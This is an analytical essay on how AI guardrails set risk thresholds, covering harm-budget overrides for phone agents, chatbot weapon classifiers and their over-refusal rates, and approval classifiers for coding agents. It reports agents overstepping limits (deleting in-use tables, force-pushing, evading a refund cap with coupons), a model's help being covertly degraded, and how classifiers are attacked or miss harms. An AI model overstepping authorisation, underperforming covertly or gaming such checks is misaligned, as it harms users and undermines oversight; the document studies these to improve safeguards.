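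1. For each possible cutoff, find the candidates that would pass.
2. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among them, or zero if none would pass.
3. Calculate the CVaR of these ratings across the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cutoff at which the result, and the result for every lower cutoff, is within the target.

Suppose the target is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a cutoff of 0.3, the CVaR is 0.18 and the margin is 0.05, for a total of 0.23. At the next cutoff, 0.4, the CVaR is 0.22 and the total is 0.27. The developer therefore chooses 0.3.

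The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer often disagrees with people, because the method checks the cutoff against human ratings. But with a poor scorer, the cutoff has to be so low that the system declines many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues note that running the system costs more as the target tightens, and that the cost could grow without limit if the system were never allowed to decline. The system also generates several answers for each one it uses, and the developer has to pay for the human ratings. Like Bengio's guardrail, the method assumes that declining is harmless.

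The main guarantee is also only approximate for a finite sample, but a stricter alternative holds for any sample size. With 1,000 rated prompts and 95% confidence, its margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points in the share of prompts above any level of harm. If the developer wants to limit the CVaR of the worst 5%, the calculation must therefore treat most of that 5% as having the worst possible rating. Firm guarantees about rare harms need far more human ratings than guarantees about the average.

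### A harm budget for a phone agent

An agent that operates a phone can send money or share private photos before its owner notices. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a safety override for such agents that lets the user set a limit on harmful actions. It is a research system, unlike the approval checks that some coding agents already have.

CORA gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the current screen and recent steps. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or make the agent reconsider. Both models treat text on the screen as untrusted, so a pop-up with new instructions should not change the goal.

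The threshold comes from a sample of n actions that reviewers or software have labelled harmful or harmless. CORA uses the highest threshold for which:

(harmful actions in the sample that would pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

Suppose the sample has 99 actions. Seven are harmful, with scores of 0.15, 0.32, 0.48, 0.61, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.95.

| Budget | Harmful actions that may pass | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
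| 0.5% | No threshold qualifies | The agent executes nothing by itself |
| 1% | 0 | Just below 0.15 |
| 3% | 2 | Just below 0.48 |
| 5% | 4 | Just below 0.77 |
| 8% | All 7 | 1, so every action passes |

The extra 1 stands for the next action, which is assumed, as the worst case, to be harmful and executed. If that action comes from the same source as the sample, each of the 100 actions is equally likely to be the new one. The chance that the next action is both harmful and executed is then, on average, no more than the budget. The extra 1 also explains the first row, because a budget of 0.5% needs at least 199 labelled actions.

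In the last row, the agent's own rate of harmful proposals is already within the budget, so the override blocks nothing. This is possible because the formula divides by all proposed actions, not only those the phone executes. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions and the phone executed 100, 50 of them harmful, the formula would give a rate of 5%, although half of the executed actions did harm. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, which is how Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget.

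### How well the budget worked

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 risky phone tasks and 150 harmless ones. On the risky tasks, 4.37% of all steps were harmful and executed with CORA, compared with 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM without it. CORA's advantage was executing about 80% of steps instead of 44%. As a share of executed steps, harm was slightly lower with CORA, at 5.34% against 6.42%. The researchers call the share of executed steps "goal achievement", but a phone can execute most of an agent's steps without completing the task.

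Some comparisons with other systems are doubtful. For GPT-5 mini, the paper reports harmful executed steps as 0.40% of all steps but 0.34% of executed steps. The second figure cannot be lower than the first under the paper's definitions.

CORA interrupted harmless activity much more often on one test than on another. On the 150 harmless tasks, it sent 0.42% of steps to the second model. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another research team, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones. An ordinary vision-language model used as a critic caught 29% of the unsafe cases on MobileRisk and flagged 10% of the safe ones. CORA's budget limits missed harm but not over-refusal, so CORA could stay within a 5% budget and still interrupt the user frequently.

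In separate tests with 1,075 actions and a 5% budget, the threshold kept executed harm at 2.42% while the phone agent executed 90% of actions. When the test compared designs for the second model, executed harm at the same threshold was 5.67%, above the budget, and the agent executed 93% of actions. The second model had probably allowed some actions that the threshold had blocked. The guarantee covers only the threshold, so anything that can reverse a block needs its own check.

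With the threshold fixed at 0.7, protecting the user's goal from on-screen instructions also reduced executed harm from 5.58% to 1.30%. Without this protection, CORA had to lower its threshold from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the budget.

### What the budget leaves out

The guarantee is an average over many samples and many future actions. One user's phone may do worse than this average if its sample contained too few of the harmful actions that receive low scores. Harm also adds up over a task, so at a 5% rate, 20 steps could involve one harmful action on average.

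The guarantee also assumes that future actions resemble the sample. New apps, different languages, redesigned screens and attackers who look for harmful actions with low scores weaken this assumption. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to sample actions from the apps that the user opens most, but they don't claim that this restores the full guarantee.

CORA labels each action as either harmful or not, so changing the wrong phone setting uses as much of the budget as sending someone's savings to a thief. The risky test tasks have three severity levels, but the threshold formula doesn't use them. The formula's proof would still hold if harm could take any value from 0 to 1, so a designer could count a wrong setting as 0.01 and stolen savings as 1. Someone would then have to choose those values. Even then, the budget would limit expected harm, so many small harms could use up as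 much of it as one disaster.

Letting the user alone set the budget is also questionable. In a third of the risky tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as stealing private information. A user-set budget would let that person decide how much protection the victims get. It makes more sense for mistakes that harm only the user, such as an unwanted purchase, than for mistakes with messages, payments or data that affect others.

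### Insuring each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes to set the attitude to risk in a contract. Before an agent changes a database or pays a refund, the system estimates how much more loss the action could cause than a safe default, and adds a margin for error. If this amount fits within the remaining budget, the system deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise it uses the default, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out or sending a large refund to a human for approval. In a test with three language models and a real database, the system prevented all losses in 30 runs with a budget of 500, but deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400, so this budget ruled it out. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two. The contract's budget therefore mattered at least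 as much as its risk measure. In an early version, an agent could avoid the limit on a $500 refund by issuing ten $50 coupons, until Chen made the system add up related payments.

The contract uses the entropic measure, which gives rapidly increasing weight to larger harms. Its standard form is:

risk(Z) = (1/θ) × ln E[e^(θZ)]

The parameter θ sets the degree of caution. Near zero, the measure is close to the expectation, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case. With θ at 0.1, a 1% chance of a harm of 10 has a risk of 0.17. Doubling the harm to 20 raises the risk to 0.62, more than three times as much. The measure therefore lacks positive homogeneity, a property Nagaraj and Lee also reject for AI agents, so it is not coherent. It is still convex, so the risk of a blend of two exposures never exceeds the weighted average of their separate risks. Chen also values its consistency over time,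 which lets the system assess a long task one step at a time. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, so third parties would have no say in θ or the budget unless a regulator or an insurer required terms that protect them.

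## Chatbot filters that refuse requests

The overrides for language models and phone agents in the last section were research prototypes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, runs filters on its commercial products, where one threshold applies to nearly everyone who uses a model. It has published how often some of these filters refuse ordinary requests and how well they resist people paid to defeat them.

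### How a classifier decides

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it.

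The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from them. Whoever writes the constitution therefore decides what counts as harm before anyone picks a threshold.

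The output classifier produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores are 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. Their average is 0.21, but the system stops the answer at the third score. A long technical answer has more chances to cross the threshold than a short one, even if it is harmless.

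A filter with a lower threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations. They also capped refusals on two other test sets at 5%. CORA, the override for phone agents, instead caps missed harm and sets no limit on over-refusal.

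A developer who caps over-refusal doesn't have to estimate how bad a missed harm would be, but the choice of cap implies an estimate. Someone who chooses a 0.5% cap over a 5% cap has judged that the extra attacks the looser cap would stop don't justify the extra refusals.

### From the prototype to the 2026 version

| Version | Subjects | Refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic | Performance against attacks |
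|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% | Nobody got all ten test questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model gives |
| Improved 2025 version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | Stopped 95% of automated attacks, against 14% without it |
| Improved 2025 version | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% | Stopped more of a sample of earlier attacks than the prototype did |
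| 2026 version | All four kinds of weapon | 0.05% | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten questions. About 183 actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of them found such a method, but the prototype refused 44% of requests, which is too many for a chatbot that a company could sell.

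The fall from 44% to 0.38% is partly due to the narrower range of subjects. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A classifier that reads Claude's internal activity, and needs very little compute, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that needs more. The system then uses a weighted average of their two scores to decide whether to flag a query. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

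The paper contrasts that with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own comparison of systems lists 0.073% for the previous generation. Measured against the previous generation, over-refusal fell by about a third, rather than seven eighths. An intermediate design flagged even less, 0.036%, but needed eight times as much computing power, so the last step mainly reduced computation.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if it gets the chatbot to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Attackers found one such weakness in the current generation in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four, so the lower count could be partly luck.

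Most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it flags only 0.05% of queries. Suppose 20 in every million queries are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter catches them all. It flags 500 queries per million, so 480 of those flags are mistakes.

### Fable 5 sends requests to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these filters removed, for a small group of approved organisations.

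Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes justified diversions as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate, and Anthropic's announcements about Fable don't give one.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, gives some idea of the mistakes these filters make. It tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

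| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance, but the filter clearly wasn't separating coursework from dangerous research. The broad blocking was largely deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

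The average of 5% is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular user is diverted. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 users have 2% of their sessions diverted, and the other 30 are biologists who have 95% diverted. The average is 4.8%, but it is 95% for the worst-affected 3% of users. A developer that judges harm by its worst cases and over-refusal by its average will tend to overlook a small group of users who receive most of the unnecessary refusals.

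The original design also limited Fable's help with building advanced AI models by making its work less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After complaints, Anthropic made these limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the filters. A hidden limit is worse than an open refusal in one important respect, because users who don't know about it can't report a mistake or switch to another model. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because the people it was limiting included its competitors.

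### Later changes to Fable's filters

Three days after the release, the US government imposed a much stricter limit. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable's cybersecurity filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do everything described in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

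In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution and retrained the filter. Biology-related diversions fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or homework benefited most, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. But Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't give the share it missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% drop came from a better classifier or from accepting more risk.

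The next version, Fable 5.1, triggered the cybersecurity filters about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes this partly to new rules that allow the model to find software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. Redefining a request as harmless removes a refusal without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic acknowledged that these filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

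### Near-worst-case limits for a few subjects

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to a dangerous subject. It calls this range of blocked requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic is far more permissive on most other topics. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports very low rates of over-refusal on tests of ordinary policy topics, user wellbeing and bias. In the same document, Anthropic judges that the unfiltered model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

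A formula from Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI guardrails, shows how one risk measure can produce both attitudes:

risk = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm

The designer chooses ε, between 0 and 1, to allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. The formula gives the expected harm when ε is 0 and the worst case when ε is 1. Suppose ε is 0.01, harm runs from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks any answer with a risk above 0.005.

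| Request | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting poem about a colleague | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | Allow |
| Technical question about a dangerous virus | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | Block |

The virus question has nine times the poem's risk, even though its expected harm is only a tenth of the poem's. Lowering the chance of harm from the virus question to one in a billion would hardly reduce its risk, because the second term alone contributes 0.01. If the threshold is below ε, the filter blocks every question that could conceivably lead to the worst outcome. Fable did roughly this with biology at launch. In these terms, the August update removed school biology and everyday medicine from the subjects where catastrophe counts as possible.

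There are good reasons to treat a few subjects this way. A biological weapon could kill people who never used the chatbot, and nobody could reverse the harm or compensate them. Probability estimates are also least reliable for these subjects. Under the cost-ratio rule, a filter might have to block a request with a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, but no developer has enough data to check whether a classifier can tell one in a million from one in ten thousand. Attackers also disguise their requests as ordinary research. An insulting poem, by contrast, does limited damage, and the developer can learn from complaints and adjust the filter.

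This reasoning considers the worst outcome of answering a request but not of blocking one, which can also be terrible if it delays a vaccine or a treatment. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In Eslamimehr's design, the downside of refusing a harmless request counts only when choosing among responses that already pass the risk limit, so no medical benefit could justify an answer that exceeds it. A developer who adopts such a rule is making a moral judgment, not a biological one, that preventing deaths from misuse takes priority over preventing deaths from slower research.

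*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic by arguing that the practical alternative to getting Opus in 5% of cases was getting it all the time, because Anthropic would not have released Mythos to the public. This is a convincing defence of the launch, since even biologists kept the model they already had. It is less convincing as a reason to keep the filter broad for long, because Anthropic could narrow it after the launch without withdrawing the model.

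### Weaker models, partial answers and trusted access

A user loses less when a filter sends a request to a weaker model than when it refuses the request. If Opus's answer is worth 80% as much as Fable's, the user loses a fifth as much from a needless diversion as from a needless refusal, and the cost-ratio rule puts the cutoff for diversions about a fifth as high. A developer can therefore justify a stricter cutoff for diversions than for refusals, provided the weaker model isn't capable of the harm in question.

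Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that companies using Claude through its programming interface have to set up the fallback to the weaker model themselves. People using Anthropic's own apps can turn off the fallback, but the filters will still block their requests. The filters also check files, search results and other material that Claude reads, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those stopped by the biology filter. A user may therefore be charged for a harmless biology question that the filter blocks by mistake.

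Eslamimehr's design includes another alternative to refusal, a partial answer called a "bounded safe completion", which answers only as far as is safe. If a general explanation of the virus could do at most a tenth of the harm of a full answer, the risk in the example falls from 0.0101 to 0.001, well under the limit. A student might learn everything they wanted from that explanation, but it would be little help to a virologist who needs the technical detail.

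Trusted-access schemes are meant for people like that virologist. The same question is less risky from someone whose identity and work the developer has checked, because fewer such people intend harm. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and runs the second with the US government. According to George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work.

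These schemes have reached few people so far. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, said that the life-sciences scheme had enrolled its first participants and that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. A researcher elsewhere might do the same work with the same precautions and still get the weaker model.

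Credentials don't prove good intentions. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports on misuse cases that Anthropic published. If scientists are among those misusing the model, a scheme that checks only a person's profession would admit some people it is supposed to exclude. It would also need to check what they are working on and monitor how they use the model.

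### Comparing refusals across models

Eslamimehr also compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sending the same 84 prompts to each. All ten rarely gave harmful help, and they differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests and whether they suggested a safe alternative when they refused. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the tested differences between the Claude or Gemini models and GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 remained statistically significant. Seven other differences did, all involving the smaller models GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano.

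The comparison can't show which company's models over-refuse most, because each model answered each prompt only once, other language models graded the responses, and these graders produced usable scores for fewer than half of the 794 responses.

The weights in the study's overall score also reflect an attitude to risk. Avoiding harmful help counts for 45%, usefulness on harmless requests for 25%, helpful redirection for 15% and avoiding over-refusal for 15%. A model that refused everything, with a good redirection each time, would score 0.60, while one that answered everything in full, including the most harmful requests, would score 0.40. Someone who cared mostly about usefulness could choose weights that reversed this order. Eslamimehr acknowledges that the weights are not universal and that the results need checking with other weights.

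Filters like Fable's make such comparisons harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. If prompts were passed on, Fable 5's score could be partly based on Opus 4.8's answers.

### Filters that the deployer can adjust

Anthropic sets Fable's thresholds itself, while Google lets the developers who build on Gemini set theirs, except for core harms, which Google always blocks. Adjustable filters make sense where the right threshold depends on the audience. A homework app for children and a website for crime novelists need different limits on violent language, and their developers know their users better than Google does. If a developer chooses badly, most of the harm falls on its own users, who can complain or leave.

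This reasoning doesn't hold for weapons. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on the same model and 999 of them choose a strict filter. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the remaining company's product. The public's protection then depends on the company with the weakest filter, and the people at risk aren't its customers. A threshold that every company has to accept is therefore much easier to defend for biological weapons than for insults.

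Defaults matter too, because many developers never change them. Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default for recent models. A developer may leave them off without considering the question, in which case Google has in effect chosen the attitude to risk for that product's users.

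## Coding agents whose actions are approved by a second AI

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands on a programmer's computer, and some of its mistakes are hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Others uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a production database.

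Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. Users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

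Anthropic sets the thresholds of Fable's filters for nearly everyone, but companies and individual programmers can change many of auto mode's rules. So several people may have shaped the attitude to risk in a single session.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic's design has three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do commands that the user has chosen to allow. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
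2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits later.
3. A classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and may allow it. Because this second stage sees only flagged actions, it can remove needless blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed.

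The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Without this information, the classifier can't make some checks. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the classifier can't determine whose job it is.

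A block rarely ends the task, because the agent receives a reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users and organisations can't change these two limits.

### The exchange rate between needless blocks and missed harms

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

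| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the true miss rate is higher if unnoticed actions are harder to recognise.

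By adding the reasoning stage, Anthropic accepted more missed harms in return for fewer needless blocks, and the test results imply an exchange rate between the two. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous. For each action, the reasoning stage on average:

- avoids (8.5% − 0.4%) × (1 − d) needless blocks;
- adds (17% − 6.6%) × d missed harms.

If a needless block costs *B* and a missed harm costs *H*, the reasoning stage is worth having when:

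*H* / *B* < 0.081 × (1 − d) / (0.104 × d)

Anthropic doesn't give d in its article, so the table tries several values.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Needless blocks avoided | Extra missed harms | Break-even *H* / *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 0.1 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 809 | 1 | 780 |
| 100 | 802 | 10 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 729 | 104 | 7 |

If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the reasoning stage avoids about 809 needless blocks but misses about one more harm. Anyone who keeps the stage is then treating a missed harm as less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. The extra misses come from only five or six of the 52 test cases, so the true break-even ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 370 to 1,700. The base rate matters even more, since ten times as many dangerous actions would reduce the ratio to 77. For leaks, the ratio is higher, about 2,100 at 10 in 10,000, because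 the reasoning stage mistakenly releases fewer of them.

If each needless block delays the agent by 30 seconds while it finds another way, 780 of them add up to six and a half hours. Most companies would lose much more than that if an agent wiped a production database, but much less if it deleted an old branch that a colleague could restore. Anthropic's miss rate counts each of these as one missed action, so it can't show whether the actions the reasoning stage wrongly releases are mostly mild.

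The fast filter would be hard to use alone. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 needless blocks after about 235 actions and go back to asking the user. At 0.4%, this would take about 5,000 actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains". That judgement requires weighing wrongly approved actions against wrongly blocked ones, and Anthropic hasn't published a weighting.

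### Comparing the classifier with people

To justify the new default, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, the text of one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. The published totals are enough to work out how often they agreed:

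| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

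The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers usually do, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. The commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier test, its main weakness was wrongly concluding that the user had consented, and a dangerous command that appears from nowhere probably has no support in the user's messages. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped, and a tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

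People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. The session was short, and the requests described actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, in plain language. The 13.6% in Anthropic's study is therefore not a general measure of human attention, although long sessions full of technical commands are closer to what programmers face.

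Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious actions, such as deleting rows from a production database, scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale. But an AI model did the grading, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions, because they cover only flagged ones.

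The company has a commercial interest in these results. It says auto mode makes its models more practical for long tasks, and that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. It also designed the comparison that supported the new default. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a fairer test would probably still find one, but an independent study would be a better basis for deciding what checks millions of commands need before they run.

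### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes several kinds of rule, written by different people.

| Rule | Who can write it | What can override it during a session |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute denial, applied before the classifier | Organisation or user | Nothing |
| Hard rule in the classifier, such as the ban on leaking data | Anthropic, organisation or user | Nothing |
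| Soft rule in the classifier, such as the ban on force-pushing | Anthropic, organisation or user | An exception or an explicit request |
| Exception to soft rules | Anthropic, organisation or user | A hard rule or an absolute denial |
| Explicit request | User, in conversation | A hard rule or an absolute denial |

A hard rule resembles a worst-case measure because neither a low probability of harm nor a large benefit can justify a forbidden action. If the quickest way to end an outage were to send a confidential log file to an outside company, the ban on leaks would still apply, and the user would have to leave auto mode or send the file by hand.

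A soft rule makes an exception for actions the user has authorised, which is different from making an exception for low-risk actions. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" lifts the ban on force-pushing, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't, even though the force-push would do the same damage in both cases. The explicit request shows that the user wants the action and has accepted the consequences, which is a good reason to allow it if those consequences fall on the user.

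Programmers can't delete their organisation's soft rules, but they can override them with personal exceptions. For example, if a company adds a soft rule against changing its production servers and a programmer adds an exception for one of them, the exception applies. A company that wants a firm ban has to make it a hard rule or, better, an absolute denial in the settings that it manages centrally.

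Absolute denials match only tools, commands and file locations, so they cannot enforce the many sensible rules that depend on something else. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in ordinary language. An automated count found that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and checks by human annotators suggested that the true share was well below that. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects. A company has to leave such a rule to the classifier, so even a hard rule depends on the classifier correctly deciding whether an action falls under it.

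Anthropic still makes most of the choices for users who never open the settings. It sets dozens of default rules, and users who keep them also receive later changes. In March the defaults blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but newer versions usually allow it. A user who writes a personal list of hard rules and leaves out the line that includes the defaults removes Anthropic's ban on leaks.

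### How Codex combines risk and authorisation

OpenAI released a similar override, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders and run commands without network access. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox, and Auto-review gives that decision to a separate AI agent.

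In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer rates an action's risk and how clearly the user has authorised it. OpenAI (2026) says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk actions with enough authorisation. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a blog post about the software, adds that there are four risk levels and that the reviewer always denies "critical" actions, so even a user's explicit request cannot get one approved.

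Codex gives the organisation clearer priority than Claude Code's soft rules do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that users can write their own review policy, but the organisation's managed policy takes precedence. A user can also approve one retry of a denied action. The reviewer treats this approval as evidence of authorisation, but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

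Neither company states a formal risk measure. The documentation for Codex names risk levels, and an earlier version of Anthropic's settings page mentions "an internal severity scale" without defining it. A user can't tell from the labels whether the reviewer judges an action by its average harm or its worst case. The reviewer is a language model following written instructions, so it may not judge the same way every time.

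Developers can be more open about how they measure risk. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system that decides which permissions an agent needs for a task. The paper's total of unnecessary permissions counts those in the most sensitive category triple. Anyone who thinks they should count ten times as much can redo the calculation.

### Why the two companies' figures don't compare

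Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1% of the actions it reviews and denies 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. These figures measure different things from Anthropic's 0.4% and 17%, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is slightly more disruptive but misses much less.

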